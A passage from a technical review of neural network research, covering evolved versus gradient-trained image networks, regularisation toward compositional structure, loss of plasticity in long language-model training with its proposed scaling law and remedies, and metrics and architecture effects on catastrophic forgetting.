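A weight sweep varies one weight, holds the others fixed, and redraws the image at each value. In the evolved skull network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Sweeps of the trained networks mostly distorted the image. When a weight changed the size of the trained apple, the stem changed too.

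Kumar and colleagues judged all this by eye. They tried to print the most favourable sweeps for both kinds of network while keeping them typical, and they published the complete set. This is a good answer to the suspicion of cherry-picking, but a quantitative measure is still needed. Comparing every picture in a sweep with its mirror image could measure how well the sweep preserves symmetry.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network was well organised in combinations of units rather than in single ones. They redrew the hidden layers using the combinations that accounted for the most variation. The pictures became slightly more orderly but remained far less orderly than the evolved network's. Sweeping a weight matrix along random directions, which does not favour single units, still left the evolved images recognisable and distorted the trained ones. Trained networks with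 only ReLU units showed the same disorder, so the mixture of activation functions does not explain it.

Human selection is a more serious problem. Each generation in Picbreeder came from random changes to a network's weights, and visitors kept the results they liked. Over many generations, this favours networks whose weights can change without ruining the picture, which is what a weight sweep measures. Gradient descent only had to match one image. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that people also like symmetry, and suggest that this taste helped visitors find useful regularities early. The experiment therefore shows that a much better-organised network exists for the same image, but it's weaker evidence that gradient descent is a poor way to find one.

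Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, reran Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people. With the standard settings, the models' pictures scored 0.614 for visual variety, compared with 0.681 for the human collection and 0.612 for random choices. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities raised the score to 0.665, but 10% to 20% of those pictures were unintelligible patterns. Earle and colleagues did not test whether human selection is necessary for a unified representation, because they compared images rather than hidden units. Weight sweeps on their networks could help test this, although vision-language models have probably absorbed some human taste from their training data.

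### Did architecture make the difference?

The evolved and trained networks had the same layered architecture, which allowed both solutions but did not determine which one the search reached. This weakens any argument that an architecture causes a coherent representation, unless the comparison also controls for training.

Architecture still had some influence. NEAT searched for both the wiring and the weights, and its solution leaves most of the layered network's connections at zero, whereas gradient descent had to search the dense layered network. When Kumar and colleagues trained the original evolved wiring from random weights, all three random seeds got stuck and failed to produce the skull. Wiring that can represent a well-organised solution may therefore be harder to train.

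Kumar and colleagues think the order of learning matters most. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors between iterations 20 and 36, long before any of them resembled a skull, and later networks built on it. Gradient descent optimised for the final image from the start. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks with Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. This suggests a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent, but a network's size is only an indirect sign of duplication.

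Gradient descent sometimes reuses one mechanism instead of duplicating it. In the routing experiments of Saxe and colleagues, it favoured a shared pathway when the architecture provided one and enough routes used it.

### A narrow range of depth and connectivity

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, asked whether a different architecture would let gradient descent find a better-organised solution. They kept the skull network's evolved wiring, randomised the other weights and retrained it. With suitable settings, the hidden pictures became partly symmetrical, though the result was fragile. This is more encouraging than the three failed runs above and suggests that wiring can help when training succeeds.

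They then developed a way to find suitable wiring without evolution, called similarity-based pruning:

1. Train a dense network to draw the image.
2. Within each layer, find pairs of units with similar hidden pictures.
3. Remove one unit of each pair at random, along with its connections.
4. Train the remaining network further, and repeat.

Two rounds of pruning reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343. To score the result, Do and colleagues added 0.5 to each non-zero weight in turn and had a vision-language model compare the new image with the original. The compositional score is the share of weights that pass this test. The table gives the scores for different pruning methods and optimisers.

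| Method | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three standard pruning methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Muon | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity-based pruning, more exact Muon | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The standard methods pruned the networks to about the same number of weights, so sparsity alone does not explain the difference, and which connections remain seems to matter more than how many. The benefit from Muon is surprising because networks trained with a simplified version of it memorised routes separately in Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments. Do and colleagues attribute the benefit to a lower final training loss.

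Depth had a large effect too. Do and colleagues varied it by up to three layers in each direction while keeping the pruning and training settings the same. The score peaked at a different depth for each image and fell quickly on both sides. For the skull, the best depth was 12 layers, and the organised hidden pictures disappeared with 11 or 13.

There are reasons to be cautious about these scores. A weight with no effect would pass a test of whether the image stays recognisable, so a network can score well because it is robust, even if it doesn't reuse a mechanism. Adding 0.5 is also a proportionally much bigger change to a weight of 0.1 than to a weight of 5, so the test differs between networks with different weight sizes.

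The description of the test is also contradictory. According to the main text, "Yes" means the image kept its identity, which counts in the network's favour. But the printed prompt asks whether the image has changed meaningfully, so "Yes" means the opposite. A high score would mean that many weights alter the image's content if Do and colleagues counted the "Yes" answers to that prompt. The hidden pictures support their ranking of the pruning methods, but this is again a judgement by eye.

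The theory doesn't explain the narrow range well. It assumes that, at the right width and depth, almost every weight setting with low loss is compositional. But for a task with three parts, the formula limits the compositional share to 56%, and the table of predictions gives 0.26%. In a simulation of such a task, the best width matched the theory, but good results extended over a wider range of depths than predicted.

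The practical value is also limited. Do and colleagues predict the best depth from how well the target image compresses, but with a margin of six layers either way. If one layer can destroy the structure, a designer would still have to try many depths.

Each of these networks learned only one image, and varied data might force a network to reuse one mechanism. Kumar and colleagues reply that the image shows the network's output for every possible input, so it is more like everything a language model can do than like one of its answers. They also accept that training on many skulls might lead a network to learn symmetry, and propose this as an experiment. Do and colleagues trained one network on the skull, the butterfly and the apple together and found no compositional structure. But those three images have little in common besides rough symmetry, so a thousand different skulls would be a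 fairer test.

### Training a network to be regular

If the search process matters so much, changing the training objective might work better than changing the architecture. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried this with a second network, which they call a unified factored organiser. It is an autoencoder with a very narrow middle layer, so it can reproduce only patterns that fit a simple description. Training the main network then minimises

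total loss = task loss + λ × the organiser's reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the pressure towards regularity. Each training step works as follows:

1. Record the main network's activations and rescale them to a standard mean and spread, so that the network cannot reduce the error just by shrinking them.
2. Have the organiser compress and reconstruct them.
3. Update the main network to reduce the total loss, with the organiser frozen.
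4. Update the organiser, but only on the activations it already reconstructs best.

The update in step 4 is selective because if the organiser learned to reconstruct everything, it would adapt to the irregular activations and nothing would push the main network to change them. λ starts at zero to give the main network time to begin learning the task.

One version compresses a single unit's activations across all inputs. For the butterfly, this means describing a hidden picture of 65,536 pixels with two numbers, plus the unit's layer and activation function. Another version compresses a whole layer's activations for one input. In the successful runs, both versions produced hidden pictures that were visibly more symmetrical than those from ordinary training. But the results depended on the random seed, some networks drew the butterfly badly, and even the featured ones drew its body slightly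 worse than the ordinary network.

A regular representation can still contain duplicates. Sheppard and colleagues note that the version for single units produced many redundant hidden pictures. This makes sense, because making units alike is an easy way to make them compressible. Ten units with the same symmetrical picture might work as one mechanism or as ten copies, and only an intervention could show which. For the butterfly, Sheppard and colleagues relied on the hidden pictures and did not report weight sweeps.

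### Faster grokking, and what it costs

Sheppard and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. With weight decay alone, it took a median of 98,000 steps over eight seeds to reach 99% accuracy on the other half. With both weight decay and an organiser for individual attention weights, it took 8,000, about a twelfth as many.

Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that the organiser adds computation to every training step, but they do not measure how much. A rough estimate from the network sizes is that a training step of the transformer takes about 3.7 billion multiplications, and the organiser for individual attention weights adds about 0.4 billion. That organiser has nearly six times as many parameters as the transformer, but it processes only 40 sets of activations per step. The organiser for individual units processes 1,024 sets of the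 same length.

| What the organiser compresses | Median steps | Reduction in steps | Added arithmetic per step | Change in total arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attention weight across problems | 8,000 | 12.3 times | About 10% | About 11 times less |
| A layer's attention weights for one problem | 13,000 | 7.5 times | Under 1% | About 7.5 times less |
| A layer's units for one problem | 31,000 | 3.2 times | About 14% | About 2.8 times less |
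| One unit across problems | 48,000 | 2.0 times | About 260% | About 1.8 times more |

The best result is therefore still a net saving, but the version that compresses single units uses more than it saves. These estimates leave out memory traffic and the trial and error that went into choosing the organisers' settings. The versions that compress one component across problems also need an input for every possible problem, so they can't be used for ordinary language.

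The baseline may have been slow, and a stronger weight decay might have narrowed the gap. Sheppard and colleagues chose a weight decay of 0.03 partly because it made grokking happen reliably at around 100,000 steps, not because it was the fastest setting. Without any weight decay, the organiser for individual attention weights cut the median time to generalise from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but two of the eight runs with the organiser had not generalised after 4 million steps.

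The controls suggest that the selective update helps. When the organiser for individual attention weights learned from all the activations, the median time to generalise rose from 8,000 to 38,000 steps. When it kept its random initial weights, only one run in eight generalised within 150,000 steps. But a random organiser for a whole layer's attention weights still made grokking about three times faster than weight decay alone, so part of the gain may come from restricting the activations to fewer dimensions, even if the organiser has learned nothing about regularity. Sheppard and colleagues did not test whether the faster transformers used one mechanism for all problems.

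### Evidence from language models

The evidence that large language models are fractured is mostly behavioural. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it answered correctly in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered incorrectly in all three trials. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has separate mechanisms for the two kinds of object. But the same results could come from a model that has one mechanism for addition and fails to apply it to some questions.

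GPT-4 did not make this mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that a model can learn to give the right answers while remaining fractured, like the trained skull network. This is logically correct, but it means that right answers can never count against the hypothesis, so only tests of the model's internals can settle it.

Kumar and colleagues cite some internal evidence from studies in which language models did arithmetic by combining many rough rules, each for a limited range of numbers, instead of using one general algorithm. But a model could reuse the same set of rules in every context, in which case its arithmetic would be inelegant but not duplicated.

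Sheppard and colleagues see evidence on both sides. They cite other researchers' findings of simple, orderly structures in how language models represent colours and days of the week, but also a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. They suggest that models may represent common topics well and rare ones badly. Neither group has directly tested whether a large model stores several copies of one concept, and organisers have so far worked only on small networks.

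### A test for reuse

A practitioner can test for reuse by changing a mechanism in one context and measuring the effect in another:

1. Choose one operation that appears in two contexts, such as addition in physics problems and in shopping problems. Also choose an unrelated skill, such as spelling. Check that the network does well on all three.
2. Using half of the physics problems, find a unit, attention head or direction in activation space whose removal impairs addition. Confirm the effect on the other half.
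3. Make the same change while the network solves shopping problems and spells words.
4. Divide the loss of accuracy in shopping by the loss in physics to get the transfer. Divide the loss in spelling by the loss in physics to get the spillover.
5. Repeat with several components, several sizes of change and random changes of equal size. Then start from the shopping problems and test the effect on physics.

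For example, if a change lowers accuracy by 50 points in physics, 45 in shopping and 2 in spelling, the transfer is 0.9 and the spillover is 0.04.

| Transfer | Spillover | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Both contexts use one mechanism, separate from the unrelated skill |
| Low | Low | Each context has its own mechanism |
| High | High | The change damaged something general, such as the output layer |
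| Low | High | The mechanism is specific to one context and entangled with the unrelated skill |

Low transfer can be misleading if the chosen component only processes the physics problem and other components do the addition. Researchers can guard against this by using the same sets of numbers in both contexts, then copying the component's activations from one problem into another with different numbers. If the answer changes to match the source problem's numbers, the component carries information that the addition uses. Backup mechanisms can also hide the effect of removing a component, so finding no effect is not evidence of either reuse or duplication.

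A retraining test more directly tests whether an improvement in one context carries over to another in practice. Researchers can train one copy of the network on a new arithmetic rule, such as a made-up operation with its own symbol, using only physics problems. They train a second copy for the same number of steps on physics problems without the rule, then test both copies on shopping problems that require it. If only the first copy can apply the rule, the learning has transferred between contexts.

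Researchers comparing architectures should run both tests on matched networks with similar accuracy. They should choose the operations in advance and report every component they test, because reporting only a few well-chosen weights can make almost any network look organised.

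## Testing whether a network can still learn after long training

Researchers can repeat a retraining test at intervals during a long run to find out whether a network is losing plasticity.

### The probing test

At each checkpoint, researchers train a copy of the model on a probe task absent from its training data. They use the same amount of training every time, compare the copy's learning curve with those of earlier copies, and discard the copy.

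A common summary is the area under the loss curve, which is proportional to the average loss during the probe. Suppose an early and a late copy of one model give these losses:

| Copy | Start | One third | Two thirds | End | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.95 |
| Late | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.03 |

The late copy starts ahead, perhaps because it has trained on related material, but it improves more slowly and its average is 2.5% worse. A larger head start would have hidden the slower learning in the average, so reporting the whole curve is safer. Training a new network on the same probe is a useful control because it shows whether the old weights are still a better starting point than random ones.

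Researchers have known since at least 2000 that networks can lose plasticity. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the loss tends to appear after long training on changing data, and sooner in smaller networks. Much of the evidence comes from artificial tasks. For example, Liu and Mou trained a small fully connected network to memorise random labels for images of digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones (*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, 2026). After 50 sets of labels, the network's accuracy on the training images had fallen from 100% to chance.

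### Eight languages in rotation

In June 2026 Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, at the company Zyphra, applied the probing test to language models trained on ordinary text. They used pre-norm transformers of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, excluding the table that turns tokens into vectors. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated this cycle with fresh text in each language. The longest runs lasted 48 cycles, or about 1.9 trillion tokens.

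After each cycle, the experimenters trained a copy of the network on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which is not closely related to any of the eight languages. They reset the optimiser before each new language, so outdated optimiser settings are unlikely to have caused any decline.

Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The 5-million and 12-million models declined from the first cycle, while the 83-million model improved until the seventh. Larger models also improved more before they declined. The average loss during the probe fell by 0.5% in the 53-million model and by more than 1.5% in the 314-million model.

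The three smallest models also lost plasticity when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained them on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so switching between languages was not necessary for the decline. The 27-million-parameter model declined more slowly on the mixture. Its probe score fell back to its initial level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages rotated.

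These effects are small. In the three smallest models, changing which language came just before the probe changed the average loss by about 2%, which was often enough to hide the decline. To locate the turning point more precisely, the experimenters ran extra probes only after Chinese, German and Russian, which helped with Vietnamese about equally, and smoothed the results. The model learns Vietnamese best at this turning point, or onset. A model just past it may still learn much faster than a new network.

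### A scaling law for the onset

The onset comes later in larger models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted this law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of parameters outside the token table, and T is the number of 5-billion-token tasks before the decline begins.

| Parameters | Observed onset (tasks) | Fitted onset (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
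| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

The law predicts that a model with one billion parameters will start to lose its ability to learn after 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion after about 1,800 tasks, or 9 trillion tokens. Doubling a model's size lets it train on only about 1.77 (2^0.8269) times as much text before it declines. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale delays the loss of this ability but is an inefficient way to prevent it.

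Eight models are too few to establish this. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.58 to 1.08, so doubling the size could multiply the onset by anything from 1.5 to 2.1. A straight line fits the eight points almost as well as the power law, although it predicts a model left out of the fit less accurately. The straight line predicts an onset of 12.6 trillion tokens for a model with seven billion parameters.

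The predictions also extrapolate well beyond the data, since one billion parameters is about 3 times the size of the largest model tested and seven billion is about 22 times. If the scatter around the law stays the same, the 95% prediction intervals are roughly 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens for one billion parameters and 2 to 44 trillion for seven billion. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens. The law predicts onset at about 10 trillion tokens for a model of that size, but the uncertainty is large enough that onset could well come after 15 trillion.

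### Comparison with overtrained models

The extrapolations roughly agree with the results in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* by Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned checkpoints from the long training runs of public models. The one-billion-parameter OLMo-1B did worse after fine-tuning once pretraining exceeded 2.5 trillion tokens. Its checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one at 2.3 trillion. The researchers found no such decline in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

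This only weakly supports the law, because much of the harm was forgetting rather than slower learning. When Springer and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept improving its score on that task, but the model lost more of its earlier abilities. The public checkpoints also came from different points in a falling learning-rate schedule, which could have affected how they responded to fine-tuning.

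Springer and colleagues removed this second problem by pretraining small models from scratch, and they also tuned the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each amount of pretraining. In a 30-million-parameter model, very long pretraining made the new task itself harder to learn on two of six datasets. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues instead chose one learning rate for each model size, based on early training in English, so part of the decline they measured could come from a learning rate that no longer suited the weights later in training. Tuning the probe's learning rate at a few early and late checkpoints would test this.

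### Suspected causes

Three changes inside a network could plausibly make it slower to learn.

**Growing weights.** If a layer's output is normalised, only the direction of its weights matters, and a step of a given size turns a longer weight vector less. A sideways step of 0.01 turns a vector of length 1 by about 0.6 degrees, but one of length 10 by only 0.06 degrees.

**Dormant units.** A unit is dormant if its average activation is a tiny fraction of its layer's average; Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues set the threshold at 1%. With ReLU, a unit whose weighted sum is negative for every input receives no gradient and may never recover. The models in their study used GeLU, which is smoother, so dormant units were still slightly active but contributed little.

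**Attention that is too diffuse or too narrow.** The entropy of an attention head's weights p_i is

−Σ_i p_i ln(p_i)

If a head spreads its attention evenly over n positions, its entropy is ln(n). Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues called a head "lazy" if its average entropy was above 90% of the maximum, which is like spreading attention evenly over more than 500 positions. Such a head mostly computes an average of the text. They called a head "collapsed" if its average entropy was below 10% of the maximum, which is like attending to two positions or fewer.

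All three changes occurred, sometimes on a large scale. More than 95% of the units in one layer of the 53-million model became dormant, as did nearly 80% in one layer of the 106-million model. But none of the changes tracked the decline in every model:

| Suspected cause | Evidence against it as a full explanation |
|---|---|
| Growing weights | In the 106-million model, average weight size fell from cycle 8 to cycle 20 while learning got worse. In the 53-million model, it rose while learning was still improving. |
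| Dormant units | In the 12-million model, their share stopped rising after cycle 5, but the decline continued. |
| Collapsed heads | Their share rose in the 53-million model and fell in the 106-million model. |
| Lazy heads | Their share rose before the onset in the 106-million model but after it in the 12-million model. |

The causes could differ between models or act together. A simpler problem is that these measurements don't consider what the network has to learn next. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can make a diagnostic fail completely. In one of its examples, a hidden layer represents 98 of 100 inputs in separate directions and doesn't respond to the other two. The layer therefore has a high effective rank. But if the new task requires changing the outputs for only those two inputs, the gradient is zero and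 the network never improves.

Wang and colleagues then measured how often various diagnostics correctly predict which of two checkpoints will improve more on a new task. They used small fully connected networks trained on images of digits, with the pixels rearranged for each task. The share of active units was right only 35% to 39% of the time, although this figure counts ties as errors. The effective rank of the representation was right about 86% of the time, and a measure based on gradients about 90%. The gradient measure is

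(G / L) × G / (G + V)

where G is the squared size of the average gradient on the new task, L is the current loss, and V is the variance of the gradient between small batches. It is high when the gradient is large for the remaining loss and consistent from batch to batch.

This measure requires labelled examples of the new task, so computing it is close to running the first step of a probe. Wang and colleagues tested it on improvements over at most 100 steps, while the Vietnamese probe took about 9,500 steps. It could be a way to decide when to run a full probe that takes little compute, but there is not yet enough evidence to use it as a replacement.

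### Gradual change

Liu and Mou object that most experiments on plasticity switch tasks abruptly, while the real world usually changes gradually. They tested gradual change by adding intermediate steps between tasks. If a picture's label was changing from 3 to 7, for example, the target moved gradually from "certainly 3" to "equally likely to be any digit", then to "certainly 7". For other tasks, they blended the old and new inputs or mixed examples from both tasks in changing proportions.

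Networks kept more plasticity when the task changed in smaller steps. On the random digit labels, accuracy dropped sharply after about 20 abrupt changes but stayed nearly perfect when each change was spread over 50 steps. When a one-block transformer had to learn a cipher, abrupt changes seriously harmed learning after about 12 tasks, while gradual changes let the network keep learning.

Liu and Mou explain this in terms of the loss landscape. Training leaves the weights at the bottom of a valley. If the valley moves only slightly, the weights are still inside it and gradient descent can follow it, but if it moves far, the weights may end up in a poor valley. Liu and Mou prove that gradient descent can follow the valley through any number of sufficiently small changes. However, the proof assumes that each new loss is the old one with the weights slightly transformed, so an equally good solution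 is always nearby, which isn't guaranteed for real tasks.

The objection is a good reason not to expect ordinary training to cause collapses as severe as those in the random-label experiments. But it does not explain the decline that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues observed when training on a constant mixture of languages. Abrupt changes in the data may cause a fast, severe loss of the ability to learn, while very long training may cause a slow, small one.

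### Activation functions

One remedy is an activation function that keeps gradients flowing. Liu and Mou list several from earlier research. A concatenated ReLU outputs both ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), so one of the two passes a gradient whenever z is not zero. Leaky functions keep a small slope when z is negative. Fourier features use sine and cosine together, so one is steep where the other is flat.

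Rosseau, Müller and Nowé (2026), in *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry*, tested MaxMin, an activation function that groups units in pairs and sorts each pair. It turns (−1, 4) into (4, −1), while ReLU turns it into (0, 4). Sorting is non-linear because the order depends on the input, but it keeps every value and so preserves the length of the vector. MaxMin networks kept learning through long sequences of tasks, but so did ordinary ReLU networks when the experimenters controlled their weights. Rosseau and colleagues recommend ReLU for practical use.

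### Layers that preserve size in every direction

The control on the weights is based on dynamical isometry. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that describes how small changes in the layer's input change its output. A network is dynamically isometric if the singular values of every layer's Jacobian are close to one, so no layer stretches or shrinks small changes much in any direction. This helps signals cross many layers, and Rosseau and colleagues argue that it also preserves plasticity.

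They argue that a network should avoid having directions in which gradient descent changes its output very slowly, because nobody knows which direction the next task will need. Suppose the output changes 100 times faster in one direction than in another. The learning rate has to be low enough for the fast direction, or training becomes unstable. A step just large enough to remove all the error in the fast direction removes only 1% in the slow one, where halving the error takes 69 steps. With equal speeds, one step would remove all the error in both.

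To keep a weight matrix W near isometry, Rosseau and colleagues add a penalty:

‖WᵀW − I‖² = Σ_i (s_i² − 1)²

Here, I is the identity matrix and s_i are the singular values of W. The formula applies to matrices with at least as many rows as columns, and wide matrices use WWᵀ instead. The penalty is zero only if every singular value is one. Controlling only the overall size of the weights is less strict. For example, singular values of 1.4 and 0.2 have an average square of one, but the layer stretches one direction seven times as much as the other.

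The penalty can also revive dead ReLU units. It pushes the units' weight vectors to stay at right angles to each other, so when training changes the active units' vectors, the dead units' vectors turn too. Some of the dead units then respond to inputs again. Rosseau and colleagues observed fewer dormant units in networks with the penalty.

They built the penalty into a version of Adam called AdamO and tested it on sequences of 200 to 1,000 image tasks. It outperformed the earlier remedies they tried, though its lead was small when the tasks differed only in their labels. They also trained agents on four simplified Atari games in rotation for 20 cycles. Agents with standard training gradually lost the ability to learn, while those trained with AdamO performed consistently throughout. AdamO added a few per cent to training time and 4% to 5% to memory use.

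The evidence for transformers is preliminary. Rosseau and colleagues tested a four-block transformer on small images, and AdamO remained stable at a high learning rate that harmed ordinary training. They acknowledge that too strong a penalty interferes with the current task, because learning features means the network becomes more responsive in some directions than others.

### Reinitialisation

Another approach is to train normally and repair the weights when new data arrive. The simplest repair is to restart from random weights, which restores plasticity but erases everything the network has learned. Shrink-and-perturb is less drastic because it only scales the weights down and adds noise. Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation resets only the units that contribute little.

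Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, look for the smallest change to the weights that restores isometry. For a weight matrix W, the solution is

W(WᵀW)^(−1/2)

This keeps the matrix's learned directions and sets all their singular values to one. Computing it exactly takes a lot of compute, so FIRE first divides the matrix by its overall size and then repeats a quick formula that changes each singular value s to 1.5s − 0.5s³. Over four rounds, a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.

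Small singular values take longer to approach 1. If a layer 400 units wide has equal singular values, each starts at 0.05 and reaches only 0.37 after five rounds, the number Han, Park and colleagues used for their language model. Wide layers may therefore remain far from isometry, so FIRE's success is not clear evidence that exact isometry is necessary.

FIRE added less than 1% to training time. In one test, image networks trained first on 10% of a dataset and then on all of it. FIRE gave the best results for two convolutional networks, but a method that shrinks the weights by an amount based on the data did better for a vision transformer. Methods that reset individual units did poorly.

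Han, Park and colleagues also pretrained a 0.1-billion-parameter language model on a small set of Wikipedia articles and then trained it on a larger mixture of web text and the same articles. FIRE gave a lower loss than shrink-and-perturb or no intervention, and it still worked after excessive pretraining had harmed the untreated model. Restarting from random weights was worse than doing nothing, because the loss of useful knowledge outweighed the gain in plasticity. The old data remained available in all these tests, so they do not show how well FIRE would preserve knowledge without that data.

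### Weight decay

For large language models, the most practical remedy so far is weight decay, a training setting that directly limits the growth of the weights without changing the architecture. The usual value is 0.1, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also used.

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to four billion parameters with different weight decay values and fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. Values above 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning. On reasoning tasks, the best value was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a one-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. In the latter case, 0.3 gave a slightly worse pretraining loss than 0.1 (2.621 compared with 2.609), so choosing the model with the lowest pretraining loss would have led to worse results after fine-tuning.

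These results do not show that the models learned faster, because fine-tuning may have started from better representations. Higher weight decay also made the topic and sentiment of a text easier to decode from the models' activations. Han, Bordt and colleagues did not track plasticity during training. Repeating the Vietnamese probe with weight decay of 0.3 and 1.0 would show whether these settings delay the decline.

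Researchers comparing architectures should therefore include weight decay among the settings they tune separately for each one. They should also measure each model's decline from its own best probe result, because an architecture that learns Vietnamese faster at every checkpoint could still be losing plasticity sooner.

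## Testing whether a network keeps what it has learned

Probes measure how well a network learns new material. To measure retention, researchers instead test the network again on old material.

### How learning one task can damage another

Suppose two tasks share a single weight w. The loss is (w − 1)² on task 1 and (w − 3)² on task 2, and training on task 1 has already brought w to 1. Gradient descent on task 2 with a learning rate of 0.25 then gives:

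| | w | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| One step on task 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two steps on task 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

Each step improves task 2 and harms task 1. Nothing limits the harm, because the gradient comes only from task 2.

Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2021), in *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, give a formula for one such step in a network of any size:

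change in loss on task 1 = −η × (g₁ · g₂)

Here η is the learning rate, g₂ is task 2's gradient at the start of the step, and g₁ is task 1's gradient at some point along the step. The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. In the example, g₂ is −4 and g₁ is 1 halfway through the first step, so the change is −0.25 × 1 × (−4) = 1.

If the tasks depend on different weights, the dot product of their gradients is zero and training on task 2 does not affect task 1. If the gradients point in similar directions, the step improves both tasks, which is the advantage of the shared adding network.

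### Average accuracy and the drop from the peak

In a typical experiment, a network trains on several tasks in turn, and researchers test it on all the tasks so far after each one. Suppose the accuracies are:

| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% | | |
| Task 2 | 70% | 88% | |
| Task 3 | 60% | 80% | 86% |

- Average accuracy is the mean of the last row: (60 + 80 + 86) / 3 = 75.3%.
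- Average forgetting is the mean drop from each earlier task's peak to its final accuracy: (30 + 8) / 2 = 19 points.
- Learning accuracy is the mean accuracy on each task just after training on it: (90 + 88 + 86) / 3 = 88%.

Forgetting can mislead on its own, because a network that never learned a task can't forget it. Relative forgetting corrects for this by dividing each task's drop in performance by its peak performance. In the example, it is (30/90 + 8/88) / 2, or 21%.

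The scores also depend on which classes the network has to choose among. Some tests identify the task each example belongs to, and the network chooses among that task's classes. In harder tests, it chooses among all the classes introduced so far. Forgetting scores from different kinds of test are therefore not comparable.

### Width and depth

Mirzadeh and colleagues found in 2021 that making a network wider reduces forgetting, but making it deeper does not. They trained fully connected networks on images of digits, rotated further for each new task. Increasing the width from 32 to 2,048 units reduced forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 points and slightly raised learning accuracy. Making a residual convolutional network eight times wider reduced forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points on 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs.

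One possible reason is that wide networks train more lazily, so their weights change less on each task. The gradients of different tasks were also closer to perpendicular in the wider networks, which makes the dot product smaller.

Other experiments found little or no benefit from width. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) reports that forgetting hardly depended on width in three kinds of convolutional network. Those networks trained for 30 passes per task, until they fitted the training data perfectly, whereas Mirzadeh and colleagues used five. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that training to high accuracy increases forgetting because performance has further to fall. It also reports that practical networks are not wide enough to enter the lazy regime.

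But short training can't fully explain the benefit. In *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) trained networks for 60 passes per task on the much larger ImageNet collection, and making a plain convolutional network four times wider still reduced forgetting from 5.4 to 2.8 points.

A wider network usually has more parameters. In *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) varied the shape of a residual network while keeping the parameter count within 3%. The networks learned 100 classes, ten at a time, with 2,000 old examples saved for retraining.

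| Layers | Initial channels | Accuracy on new tasks | Forgetting | Relative forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 83.4% | 33.2 points | 39.2% |
| 18 | 64 | 86.4% | 35.8 points | 41.1% |
| 26 | 52 | 86.7% | 36.0 points | 41.2% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that deeper networks learn new tasks better and wider ones retain old tasks better, but their evidence on retention is weak. If accuracy on each task peaked just after training on it, the 10-layer and 18-layer networks both ended with about 51% accuracy on earlier tasks. The wider 10-layer network forgot less mainly because it had learned less, and the 1.9-point difference in relative forgetting is about as large as the variation between task orders.

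Lu and colleagues' remedy, Dual-Arch, combines a deep, narrow network with a wide, shallow one. The deep network learns the new task, and the wide one then trains to match both the correct labels and the deep network's outputs. They report better results than with a single network, using up to 87% fewer parameters. But training two networks in sequence takes extra computation, which a parameter count does not include.

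### Normalisation, skip connections and pooling

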